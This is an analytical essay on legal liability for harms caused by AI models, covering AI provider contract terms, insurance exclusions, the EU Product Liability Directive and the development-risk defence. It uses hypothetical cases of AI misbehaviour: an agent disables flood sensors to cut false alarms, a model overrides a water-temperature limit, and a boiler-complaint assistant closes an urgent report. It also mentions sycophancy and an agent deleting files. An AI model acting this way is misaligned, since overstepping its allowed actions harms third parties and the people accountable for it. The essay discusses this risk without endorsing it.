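After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly across Canada. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline did not give the discount to passengers who had already travelled. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered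 Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't identify the chatbot's technology or supplier. Suppose the airline had built it on one of Anthropic's models under Anthropic's current terms. The *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the model and its answers "as is", with no warranty of accuracy. The customer has to judge whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should check it first. The airline would therefore have no obvious claim for the wrong answer and would probably recover nothing, even though C$812 is likely to be far below Anthropic's liability cap for breach of contract.

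Anthropic's terms also require customers to warn their own users to check factual statements before relying on them. An airline could follow the terms exactly and still be liable to its passengers, since such a warning might not have helped Air Canada. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

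### Warranties and responsibility for outputs

Anthropic's terms took effect in June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's current Services Agreement (ConductAtlas) dates from 1 January 2026. The OpenAI clauses below come from the May 2025 version, but the passages ConductAtlas quotes from the newer agreement have the same wording. Google Cloud revised its terms on 12 October 2026.

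OpenAI promises slightly more than Anthropic does. It warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation said that an agent could not change a customer's settings, and the agent changed them, the customer would have a claim. But OpenAI can't document an ability it doesn't know about, so an unanticipated ability breaches the warranty only if the documentation happened to rule it out.

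Google Cloud disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models among others, warranted in its 2025 customer agreement that its online services would meet their service levels. Those levels mostly measure whether a service is running rather than the accuracy of its answers.

These terms leave customers responsible for how they use the model. OpenAI makes them "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also make customers responsible for what its agent features do on their behalf. Customers must provide suitable oversight, which includes setting "appropriate limits", but they can set limits only on behaviour they have thought of.

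Google Cloud forbids customers to use its services for "High Risk Activities", broadly those in which a failure would reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe damage. It extended the ban to AI agents in October, according to ConductAtlas. A customer can therefore be in breach because the harm was foreseeable. If the landlord in the boiler case could have expected a missed message to kill someone, it may have broken Google's terms by giving the job to a model.

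### Who covers whose lawsuits

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. All four providers offer one for intellectual property claims, which would help a customer sued by a novelist because the model had copied a passage from a book. Google Cloud offers two, one for claims about the model's training data and one for claims about its output. Microsoft's September 2023 commitment covers copyright claims over outputs if the customer kept the required safeguards on.

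Anthropic announced its copyright indemnity that December, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. By then authors and artists were suing AI companies, and business customers could see that they might be sued next. A provider that wanted to sell to them had a reason to take on the copyright risk. None of these indemnities would have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a wrong answer but did not infringe copyright.

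Customers also indemnify the providers, and against a wider range of claims. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer must cover claims related to its own applications, to what it submits to the model and to what the model produces. So if a third party sues OpenAI over something its model wrote for a customer, OpenAI can in principle require that customer to cover the claim, unless it falls under OpenAI's own promise on intellectual property. OpenAI's November 2023 *Business Terms* covered applications, inputs and breaches of the agreement, but did not mention outputs.

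Anthropic asks less of its customers, who cover claims related to prohibited uses or to inputs and other data they have provided. But every answer responds to some input, so Anthropic could argue that nearly any claim about an answer is "related to" the customer's input. An arbitrator might read the clause more narrowly, as covering complaints about the input itself, such as a claim that the customer stole it.

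### The cap, and what it leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Google Cloud and Microsoft have used similar caps. A customer that has just started using a model has paid very little, so the cap is lowest when the customer has the least experience of how the model behaves.

Both companies also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic's exclusion applies "even if such damages were foreseeable", and OpenAI's applies even if a party knew or should have known that they were possible. These clauses make foreseeability largely irrelevant between provider and customer, whereas courts put great effort into deciding whether an injured stranger's harm was foreseeable.

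OpenAI's cap does not protect a party that was grossly negligent or broke the contract deliberately. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but its cap applies only as far as the law permits, and the California Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Neither rule helps a customer much when the model's behaviour surprised everyone, since a provider can hardly have intended a fault it didn't know about. Google Cloud's cap does not apply to liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. That exception could matter in a case like the boiler one, but not when the harm is purely financial.

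Customers get much less protection when they use models that a provider is still testing. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud will pay at most $25,000 for a preview product. The list of products covered by Google's indemnity for generated content, which Google Cloud (2026) published in April, includes models such as Gemini only in their generally available versions. These limits are reasonable for a customer who is experimenting, but they mean that providers accept the least liability for their newest models, which they know least about and which are most likely to surprise them.

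### Updates, withdrawal and fine-tuning

OpenAI can update its services at any time. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to give 30 days' notice and leave. Giving the model a new ability doesn't reduce what the service can do, so OpenAI doesn't have to tell the customer, and the customer doesn't gain this right to leave. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic probably would not have triggered either provision.

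Google Cloud promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, unless it provides a similar replacement. It makes exceptions for legal changes, serious security risks and substantial economic or technical burdens. It can also end its whole agreement with a cloud customer on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so the 12-month promise protects customers less than it appears to. Anthropic can also end its agreement on 30 days' notice. It can suspend a customer's access for several reasons, including if the service would become materially more expensive to provide, for legal or other reasons, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses.

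The contract can change while the model stays the same. Google Cloud lists five dates between October 2025 and June 2026 on which it changed its cloud terms. Most of the changes were administrative, such as a new product name, but a customer has to read them to know that.

Customers who fine-tune a model generally weaken the little protection they have. OpenAI's promise on intellectual property in its services excludes claims that arise when anyone other than OpenAI modifies those services. In 2023 the exclusion expressly mentioned fine-tuning, but by May 2025 it mentioned only "modification". When OpenAI runs the training on a customer's examples, it is unclear whether OpenAI or the customer has modified the service. There is a similar uncertainty under the European Commission's guidelines. A Google clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* removes protection for outputs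 if the customer retrained the model on data it had no right to use.

None of these clauses deals with how a fine-tuned model behaves, but the customer's own indemnity might. Suppose a firm fine-tuned one of Anthropic's models on insecure code, as Betley's team did with GPT-4o, and the model then advised somebody to use antifreeze as a sweetener. If a victim sued Anthropic, the claim would arguably relate to data the firm had provided. The firm would then have to defend Anthropic and pay any damages in full, because the cap does not apply to indemnities.

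### An ability that neither side knew about

OpenAI's and Anthropic's general terms don't mention abilities that neither side knew the model had, but the general clauses still cover them. Because the provider promises so little about what the model will do, an unexpected ability is rarely a breach, and if it is, the liability cap still applies.

The clauses on suspension come closest to dealing with such a risk before it causes harm. OpenAI may suspend a customer whose use of a model could reasonably create a "credible risk of harm" to a third party, and it can do so without notice if necessary. But it has no contractual duty to suspend anyone, or to tell other customers what it has found, even if it has just cut off a customer whose agent started deleting files. In the EU, the written agreements required by Article 25(4) of the AI Act may eventually fill part of this gap for high-risk systems.

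These contracts therefore separate the authority and accountability that ISO expects a risk owner to have together. The provider has the authority to stop the model, while the customer is accountable for what it does.

### A $5 million claim

In a hypothetical example, a company maintains the plumbing and alarms in shopping centres. It pays a provider $120,000 a year for access to a model and has built an agent on it to handle faults at night. The company has told the agent to reduce false alarms. One night the agent finds that it can switch off the flood sensors, an ability that neither the company nor the provider knew it had, and it does so to stop the false alarms. While the sensors are off, a pipe bursts and water ruins the stock of several shops, which win $5 million from the company.

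The provider's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, and its indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. The company tries the indemnity first, but the provider owes nothing under it because the shops lost shoes and televisions.

The company then claims breach of contract. It has to identify a promise that the agent's behaviour broke, and the documentation probably doesn't mention flood sensors. If the claim fails, the company bears the full $5 million. Even if it succeeds, the provider may argue that money the company owes to other people is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. If the company wins that argument too, it gets $120,000, which equals one year's fees for the model and is 2.4 per cent of what the company owes.

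Insurance can change the result more than the contract does. The table excludes legal costs and the part of a claim that the policyholder usually has to pay.

| Situation | Provider pays | Insurers pay | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach proved; insurance excludes AI | $0 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
| Breach proved; insurance excludes AI | $120,000 | $0 | $4,880,000 |
| Breach proved; separate AI policy worth $2 million | $120,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,880,000 |
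| No breach proved; $5 million of ordinary cover with no AI exclusion | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |

These figures assume the company can pay. If it had only $1 million and no insurance for the claim, it would go bankrupt, and the shops would have to cover at least $4 million themselves or claim on their own insurance. With a preview model, the provider's contribution would fall from $120,000 to $25,000 under Google's limit, $1,000 under Anthropic's and nothing under OpenAI's.

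### Insurers and AI exclusions

A few years ago, the company could have hoped for the outcome in the last row of the table. US businesses usually buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. Most of these policies didn't mention AI, so if a flood was covered, it usually didn't matter whether a person or software had switched off the sensors.

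In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar harms. Each insurer decides whether to add them, so two companies whose policies look similar may have very different cover, and may discover this only after a claim.

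Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion it called "absolute" for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. It excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, whether by the policyholder or by anyone else. A company could lose cover under this wording because its supplier used AI without telling it.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays when an AI system performs worse than expected, for instance when a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. The policy might have covered Air Canada if its chatbot had become less accurate.

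Such a policy works best for a fault that someone was already measuring. The agent in the shopping centres had never done better on the only measure the company had chosen, the number of false alarms. Cover for unexpected behaviour would have to depend on the harm instead, and the insurer would have to price events it cannot describe in advance.

### Pricing a risk with no history

To set a price, an insurer normally starts from past claims. It estimates how often a loss happens and how much it costs, then adds its expenses and a margin for error. Insurers have millions of car accidents to work from but only a handful of incidents in which an AI agent found an unexpected way to do its job, and companies settled many of those in private or never reported them.

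Suppose an insurer sells $2 million policies to 200 companies that use AI agents. If one company in 1,000 makes a full claim each year, the average cost is $2,000 per policy. If one in 100 does, it is $20,000. The insurer doesn't know which rate is right, and may not find out in the first year. It would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no claims at the lower rate and a 13 per cent chance at the higher one, so a year without claims is only weak evidence that the cheaper price is safe. By the time the insurer has several years of results, its customers will be using different models.

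More customers would help only if their losses were independent. Home insurance works because most houses don't burn down in the same week. But if all 200 companies use the same model and an update introduces the same fault into every agent, they could all claim at once. The insurer would owe $400 million after collecting perhaps $4 million in premiums. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could pay for a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not for thousands of losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake.

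This gives insurers a good reason to exclude AI from general policies, where they have not charged for it, and to sell limited AI cover separately. Specialist insurers can also require tests before they offer cover. The tests would reduce known risks, but an insurer that doesn't know about the flood-sensor problem has no reason to test for it.

### Arguments for and against the standard terms

Providers can make a decent case for these contracts. They don't know what most customers use their models for, and sometimes they can't find out. For example, Anthropic has no technical access to customers' content when they use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform. The provider may not have known that the plumbing company's flood sensors existed, while the company knew that its agent could reach them and could have made it ask a person before changing them.

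Caps also keep prices down. If one customer in 1,000 caused a $5 million loss each year and the provider had to pay, it would need to charge each customer an average of $5,000 more a year. That is about 4 per cent of the plumbing company's bill, but a florist who uses the model to write newsletters may not spend $5,000 in a decade. The provider could charge more for dangerous uses, but only if it knew about them. Providers have also had trouble buying enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to meet possible claims.

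The argument is much weaker when the fault is in the model and affects everyone who uses it. The plumbing company sees only its own incidents and cannot inspect how the provider trained the model. The provider can compare reports from thousands of customers and is usually the only one that can retrain the model. But the standard terms limit its loss on each claim to at most one customer's annual fees, so the contract gives it little financial reason to look for such faults, although it does have a reputation to protect.

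The providers' own indemnities also show that they can accept a larger risk when they choose to. They cover claims that their training data infringed copyright, because they know more about that data than their customers do. They also know more about how a model behaves across many uses, but copyright claims are a fairly well-defined risk, while "anything unexpected the model might do" has no obvious limit. That is a good reason to cap cover for unexpected behaviour, but a poor one for setting the cap at a year's fees or offering no cover at all.

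### What a larger customer can negotiate

A customer with a big enough budget can ask for a separate contract, which might include a higher cap, a right to stay on one version of a model, or a promise that the provider will report serious faults. With OpenAI, such changes go in the order form, which overrides the standard agreement where the two conflict.

A cap of three times the annual fees would let the plumbing company recover at most $360,000, leaving it to cover the other $4.64 million. A fixed cap of $2 million would leave it to cover $3 million. Either cap would help only if the company could prove a breach, so it might do better to negotiate a promise first, such as that the model will not disable safety equipment without permission, though someone would have to think of that risk in order to ask for the promise. A broader indemnity for physical damage caused by a fault in the model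 would not require anyone to predict the fault, which makes a provider less likely to agree to it.

Even the US government has not shifted all of the responsibility to the developer. A version of OpenAI's agreement for government customers has stricter terms on how OpenAI may use their data, but it still makes the customer solely responsible for its use of the model's outputs. Anthropic's government version also changes which laws apply to some of the customer's duties on data. Privacy seems to have been easier to negotiate than responsibility for what the model does.

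### People who never agreed to the contract

The shops never accepted the provider's terms, so the $120,000 cap does not bind them. They can sue the provider directly for negligence or, where the law treats the model as a product, for a defect. EU product liability law also bars companies from excluding their liability to injured people by contract. But OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties, so the shops could not rely on its warranty about the documentation. They would have to show that the provider owed them a duty or sold something defective, which is difficult when another company chose to connect the model to flood sensors.

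If the shops won anyway, a provider with OpenAI's terms could demand the money back from the plumbing company, because the claim was related to the company's application. The cap does not limit that indemnity, so the company could owe the full $5 million this way too. The provider might not succeed if it was itself at fault, since California courts tend to read general indemnities narrowly when the protected party was actively negligent. If the company had already gone bankrupt, the provider could not collect and would have to bear the loss itself.

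## The EU Product Liability Directive and defects nobody could discover

To recover money from the model company, the flooded shops would have to show that the company had been careless or persuade a court that its model was a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will make claims easier for people injured by AI software. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and doesn't require an injured person to prove that anyone was at fault. But it lets a company escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

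### Which software the directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software the same whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, according to its recitals. It counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not mention general-purpose models, but a model inside an app is most likely one of the app's software components.

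The directive does not treat information as a product, so a publisher is not liable under it for dangerous advice in an e-book. A chatbot company might argue that its model's advice is also only information. The software producing the advice is probably the product, but courts will have to decide.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model this way and a firm builds it into an app for sale, the firm, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. A company that gives its model away to attract customers to its paid services is harder to classify. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks the business context probably matters more than the model being free. Many open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not count as open-source software under the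 directive.

Models placed on the EU market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, even if the harm occurs in 2029. Lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software. A model that is substantially modified after that date, including through an update, counts as a new product and falls under the new rules.

### Who can be liable

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, sells it under their own name or makes it for their own use. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component makes the whole product defective. US courts consider how far the maker of a non-defective component participated in designing the product, whereas liability under the directive depends on whether the component itself was defective.

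If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many model companies are, the injured person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it to others or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety law, which may include the AI Act, determines which modifications are substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. This test does not depend on computing power, so fine-tuning a model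 on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make a firm the manufacturer of the resulting model, even though the fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the European Commission's one-third threshold.

If the boiler case happened in the EU, the tenant's friend could claim compensation from the software firm as manufacturer of the assistant, and from the model company if its model was defective. The landlord only used the assistant, so any claim against the landlord would depend on other national law.

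### Which losses count

Only people, not companies, can claim. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. If an agent ruins a laptop that its owner uses for both work and family photographs, the owner can claim for the laptop. If the agent only deletes files, the owner can claim for the photographs but not for the work files. The old €500 minimum for property damage no longer applies.

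Under the Directive, people cannot claim for financial loss, breach of privacy or discrimination alone. This rules out many of the people in the earlier cases: the shops could not claim for their stock, Jake Moffatt for his air fare, or the hotel group's rejected applicants for missing out on a job. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for the money the agent loses. If an AI alters a woman's photograph to make her appear naked, she might have a claim if she suffers a recognised psychological injury, but not for the breach of privacy alone.

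Wagner (2024), a German law professor, criticises the exclusion of commercial property and sees no good reason to "discriminate against business interests". National law will have to cover damage to such property, so a flood that damages a flat and the shop beneath it could lead to claims under two sets of rules.

### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The factors a court must consider include the effect of any ability the product has "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Most general-purpose models do not keep learning by themselves, since their parameters stay fixed between updates, but a model that gains access to new tools has arguably acquired a new feature.

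Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" is still responsible when that behaviour hurts someone. A model company therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that a behaviour was missing from its list of risks. It also cannot avoid liability by warning customers about every conceivable side effect.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Few people could do this for a model they cannot inspect, so once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

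If the case is still too difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes that defect or link. Under Recital 48, a person suing over an AI system need not explain how the system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### One injured person and several companies

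When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A company can't reduce what it owes by blaming someone outside the supply chain, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw in its product. A court may reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault, but no contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person.

If both companies are liable and the injured person recovers everything from the software firm, the firm can seek a contribution from the model company, under rules the directive leaves to national law. The directive's ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, so the caps and indemnities in a standard API contract may still apply between the two companies and leave the software firm to pay almost all the compensation.

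The directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product agree by contract, in advance, not to seek a contribution from that company. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German and Slovak bills left this rule out, and that the German government considered existing contract law sufficient. The rule does little for firms that build on general-purpose models, because it protects small suppliers and the small company in these contracts is usually the customer.

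### The development-risk defence

Under Article 11(1)(e), a company is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces it to the debate that followed thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused severe malformations in some 4,000 babies there. A 1976 proposal for a European directive would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. Member states disagreed, so the 1985 directive included the defence but let each state reject it.

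A company can't use the defence merely because it didn't know about a defect. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the European Court of Justice held that the test is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge, provided that knowledge is accessible. If a rival laboratory has found a fault common to many models and kept it secret, other companies may still be able to use the defence. The rival could hardly use it for its own models, because it discovered the defect itself.

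It is less clear what "could be discovered" means when nobody has looked. After the accident in *Doughty*, experiments showed why the cover had caused an eruption, and nothing suggests that they needed any new science. Similarly, a laboratory could have fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2023 and asked it questions unrelated to code, had anyone thought of it. The defence will rarely protect an AI company if a defect counts as discoverable whenever existing methods would have revealed it, but it will do so much more often if someone must also have had a reason to run the experiment.

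Izquierdo Grau argues that unpredictability is an inherent risk of AI, so a manufacturer can't treat it as an unknown one. The argument holds if a court defines the defect broadly, as a tendency to behave unexpectedly, but not if the court defines it as one particular behaviour that no one had seen. Recital 32 supports the broad definition. But if every unexpected behaviour counted as a known risk, the development risk defence would never apply to AI, and the legislators kept that defence without excluding AI from it.

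Under the old directive, the test was only whether the defect was discoverable when the product went into circulation. The new one refers to the time of release or "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else.

The more natural reading of "or" is that the defect must have remained undiscoverable for as long as the company kept control of the product, but no court has yet ruled on this. A company might argue that it can choose the release date instead. But because knowledge normally grows, companies would always choose that date, and the words about control would have no effect. Recital 52 also mentions only the period of control.

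A separate defence protects a company if the defect probably arose after release. The company cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

### Where the defence is available

Freeman and colleagues, in an August 2026 update, found that nine countries had chosen to keep the development-risk defence: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland's draft law excludes it, as Finnish law already did. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that Hungary limits the defence for medicines and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. Neither source mentions an exception for AI.

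The directive still lets a country introduce a new exclusion from the defence for undiscoverable defects, covering particular categories of products, if the exclusion serves the public interest and is proportionate. The country must notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A country that already excludes the defence can keep its rule by notifying the Commission by 9 December.

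The deadline for putting the directive into national law is the same day, and many countries will miss it. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and Germany published the law on 27 October. By 4 December, Januschewsky had found only a ministerial draft in Austria.

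A directive binds governments rather than companies. Until a country passes a law to implement it, an injured person there will generally have to rely on the old national rules, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### A fault discovered after 14 months

In an invented example, a model company releases a model in the EU on 1 February 2027. A software firm uses it in an app that controls home heating and hot water. After handling many requests from the same household, the model occasionally overrides the limit on water temperature. On 1 April 2028, researchers publish the first method that can reveal this behaviour. One person is scalded in December 2027 and another in June 2028, both in a country that keeps the defence.

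First, suppose the model company serves the model through an API. The company can change the model at any time, so the model remains within its control. The software firm likewise controls its app. In June 2028, the defect has been discoverable for two months, and the directive provides no grace period, so the defence should fail for both companies even if nobody at either has read the research.

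The person scalded in December 2027 has a weaker claim, because nobody could have discovered the defect by then. A court would probably consider only what was discoverable up to the time of the injury and allow the defence, leaving this person without compensation under the directive. A literal reading of the directive might still support the claim, because the defect became discoverable while the companies still had control. But that reading would judge a company by knowledge that did not exist when the injury happened.

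Suppose instead that the company published the model's weights on 1 February 2027, as part of its business, and the software firm runs a downloaded copy that the company cannot change. If the company's control ended when it released the weights, the relevant date is 1 February 2027, and the defence succeeds even against the person scalded in June 2028, two months after the fault became public.

The injured person could argue that the company still had "the ability to supply software updates", because it could have published a corrected model for the firm to download. The definition does not specify whether the manufacturer must be able to install the update. If publishing one is enough, the relevant knowledge is what was known in June 2028, as with the API. The company would then be in a better position if it had published a correction in April and the software firm had ignored it.

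The software firm can't benefit from the earlier date in either version, because it still controls the app. The person scalded in June therefore has someone to claim from, but possibly only the smaller company. On the narrow view of control, the law protects the model company more once it can no longer correct its model.

### Adding a fine-tuner

Suppose also that a third company fine-tuned the model on heating engineers' records and supplied that version to the software firm, which built its app on it. The fine-tuner still offers updates. The table lists the main arguments each company could use against the person scalded in June 2028. These arguments are interpretations of the directive, which no court has applied to a fine-tuned model.

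| Company | Fine-tuned through the API | Fine-tuned from downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Cannot easily argue that the defect was undiscoverable or arose later, because it kept control and authorised the fine-tuning | Can argue that the defect was undiscoverable in February 2027, or that the fine-tuning caused it |
| Fine-tuner | Can argue that it is not the manufacturer, because the change took place within the model company's control | Can argue that the defect is in a part of the model it did not modify |
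| Software firm | Has no good defence, because it controls the app and is liable for its components | Has no good defence, for the same reasons |

The fine-tuner's argument about unmodified parts works better for a machine than for a model, because replacing a car's brakes leaves its steering unchanged, while fine-tuning can change behaviour throughout a model. The fine-tuner could make a stronger case by testing the original model and showing that it also overrides the limit. A court might accept this as proof that the fine-tuning was not to blame, though the directive's wording doesn't quite fit this defence.

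The model company may be able to argue that the fine-tuning was outside its control. Under recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a third party connecting a component merely by making it possible or failing to forbid it. But many open-weight licences expressly permit people to modify the model, which looks more like consent. If a court agreed, the model company could lose the defence that the defect arose later, even for copies it cannot reach.

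In either version, the model company could also argue that the fault lay in the app's design, because the software firm let a language model control hot water without a fixed safety limit. The directive gives component makers this defence. If it succeeded, the software firm would remain liable and could not recover a share of the compensation from the model company under the directive's recourse rule, which covers only companies that are themselves liable.

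### Arguments over the defence

*A (Cost)Efficiency Analysis of Development Risk in EU Law* (Frank, 2024) calls the development risk defence the most controversial exemption from producers' liability. Supporters argue that it protects innovation. A company can't remove a defect that nobody can discover, and an insurer can't easily price it, so liability might delay useful products or make them more expensive without making them safer. Most respondents to the Commission's consultation opposed abolishing the defence, according to Izquierdo Grau.

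The objection to this defence is that it leaves the cost of the injury with the person who was scalded, who knew even less about the model than the company did. The company earns money from the model and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. The directive is based on the idea that only liability without fault can fairly divide the risks of modern technology, yet this defence brings back a test much like fault.

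For AI, the argument about safety is also weaker than for many other products. What anyone can discover about a model depends partly on how much research its developer does or allows others to do, and a developer has more reason to fund new ways of finding defects if it has to pay for undiscovered ones. Excluding the defence could still be expensive. A single undiscovered fault in a widely used model could injure thousands of people, and a small software firm would go bankrupt before it had compensated them all. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

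### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over losses that the product rules exclude, such as those caused by discrimination. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

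The withdrawal is still controversial. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which the Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act doesn't compensate anyone. The phone charger is also a poor example of the gap, because the new product rules would cover an AI that caused the same damage.

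The withdrawn directive would have done more for the hotel group's rejected applicants than for anyone harmed by a defect that nobody could discover. Claims under it would have depended on fault, and a company is rarely at fault for failing to prevent something no one could have known about. Van Sparrentak also wants new rules to cover testing and development. The product rules do not cover a model that its developer has never placed on the market or put into service, such as the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

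## Proposals for assigning the risk that is left over

Even under the new product rules, some people harmed by AI will get no compensation, and some small firms will pay for faults that only a larger company could have fixed. Lawyers, researchers and campaigners have proposed ways to assign this remaining risk deliberately. They disagree about who can prevent the harm and whether that should decide who pays, so their proposals lead to different results in the boiler case, in which a landlord's AI assistant closed an urgent complaint and carbon monoxide poisoned a tenant's friend.

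### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Many economists think the law should make the party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply pay for it, an argument the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in the 1960s. That party will then prevent the harm whenever doing so costs less than the harm itself, and nobody else has to spend more to prevent it.

Suppose the fault in the boiler case gives a landlord a 1 per cent chance each year of a $2 million claim, an average loss of $20,000 a year. Checking every closed complaint by hand would cost the landlord $30,000 a year. It would cost the software firm $5,000 to stop the assistant from closing any message that mentions a boiler, and it would cost the model company $400,000 to retrain the model. The software firm can prevent the harm most cheaply. But if 200 software firms had sold products with the same fault, their separate fixes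 would cost $1 million in total, more than retraining the model. A judge who sees only one of these cases would have trouble working out which company should pay.

Nobody can make this comparison for an undiscovered fault. The software firm would not spend $5,000 to prevent something it has never imagined, however large the damages. But a company that expects to pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to fund research, monitor the model after release and start with fewer customers. Calabresi later asked which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and then to act. For an unknown fault in a model, that is usually the model company, because it hears from many customers.

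Liability can also spread an unpreventable loss across the model company's customers, but an insurance fund could spread it just as widely without a lawsuit.

### Negligence with a stronger duty of care

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that US courts should keep negligence as the main rule but make it easier for injured people to use. General-purpose models do a lot of good that their developers are not paid for, such as helping a doctor reach the right diagnosis. He thinks developers would withhold useful abilities if they had to pay for all the harm their models caused, even when they had not been careless.

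In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer gives a university a copy of its model, and the university carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. He would make the university liable for a wrong diagnosis, and the developer liable only if it had reason to expect carelessness.

His main change would let a jury find a developer negligent on the evidence of a clear malfunction, without further proof of carelessness. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. The friend would need the second definition, because a clerk who closed the boiler complaint by mistake would not have committed a crime. People probably do expect a repairs assistant not to close reports of dangerous boilers.

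But no one could tell from the malfunction whether the model company or the software firm had been careless. Following the reasoning in the university example, the friend would probably recover damages from the software firm, which is already in the most awkward position.

The law professor Gabriel Weil raises a more basic objection in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. He argues that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on behaviour that science cannot yet predict or prevent, because a court cannot identify a precaution the company should have taken.

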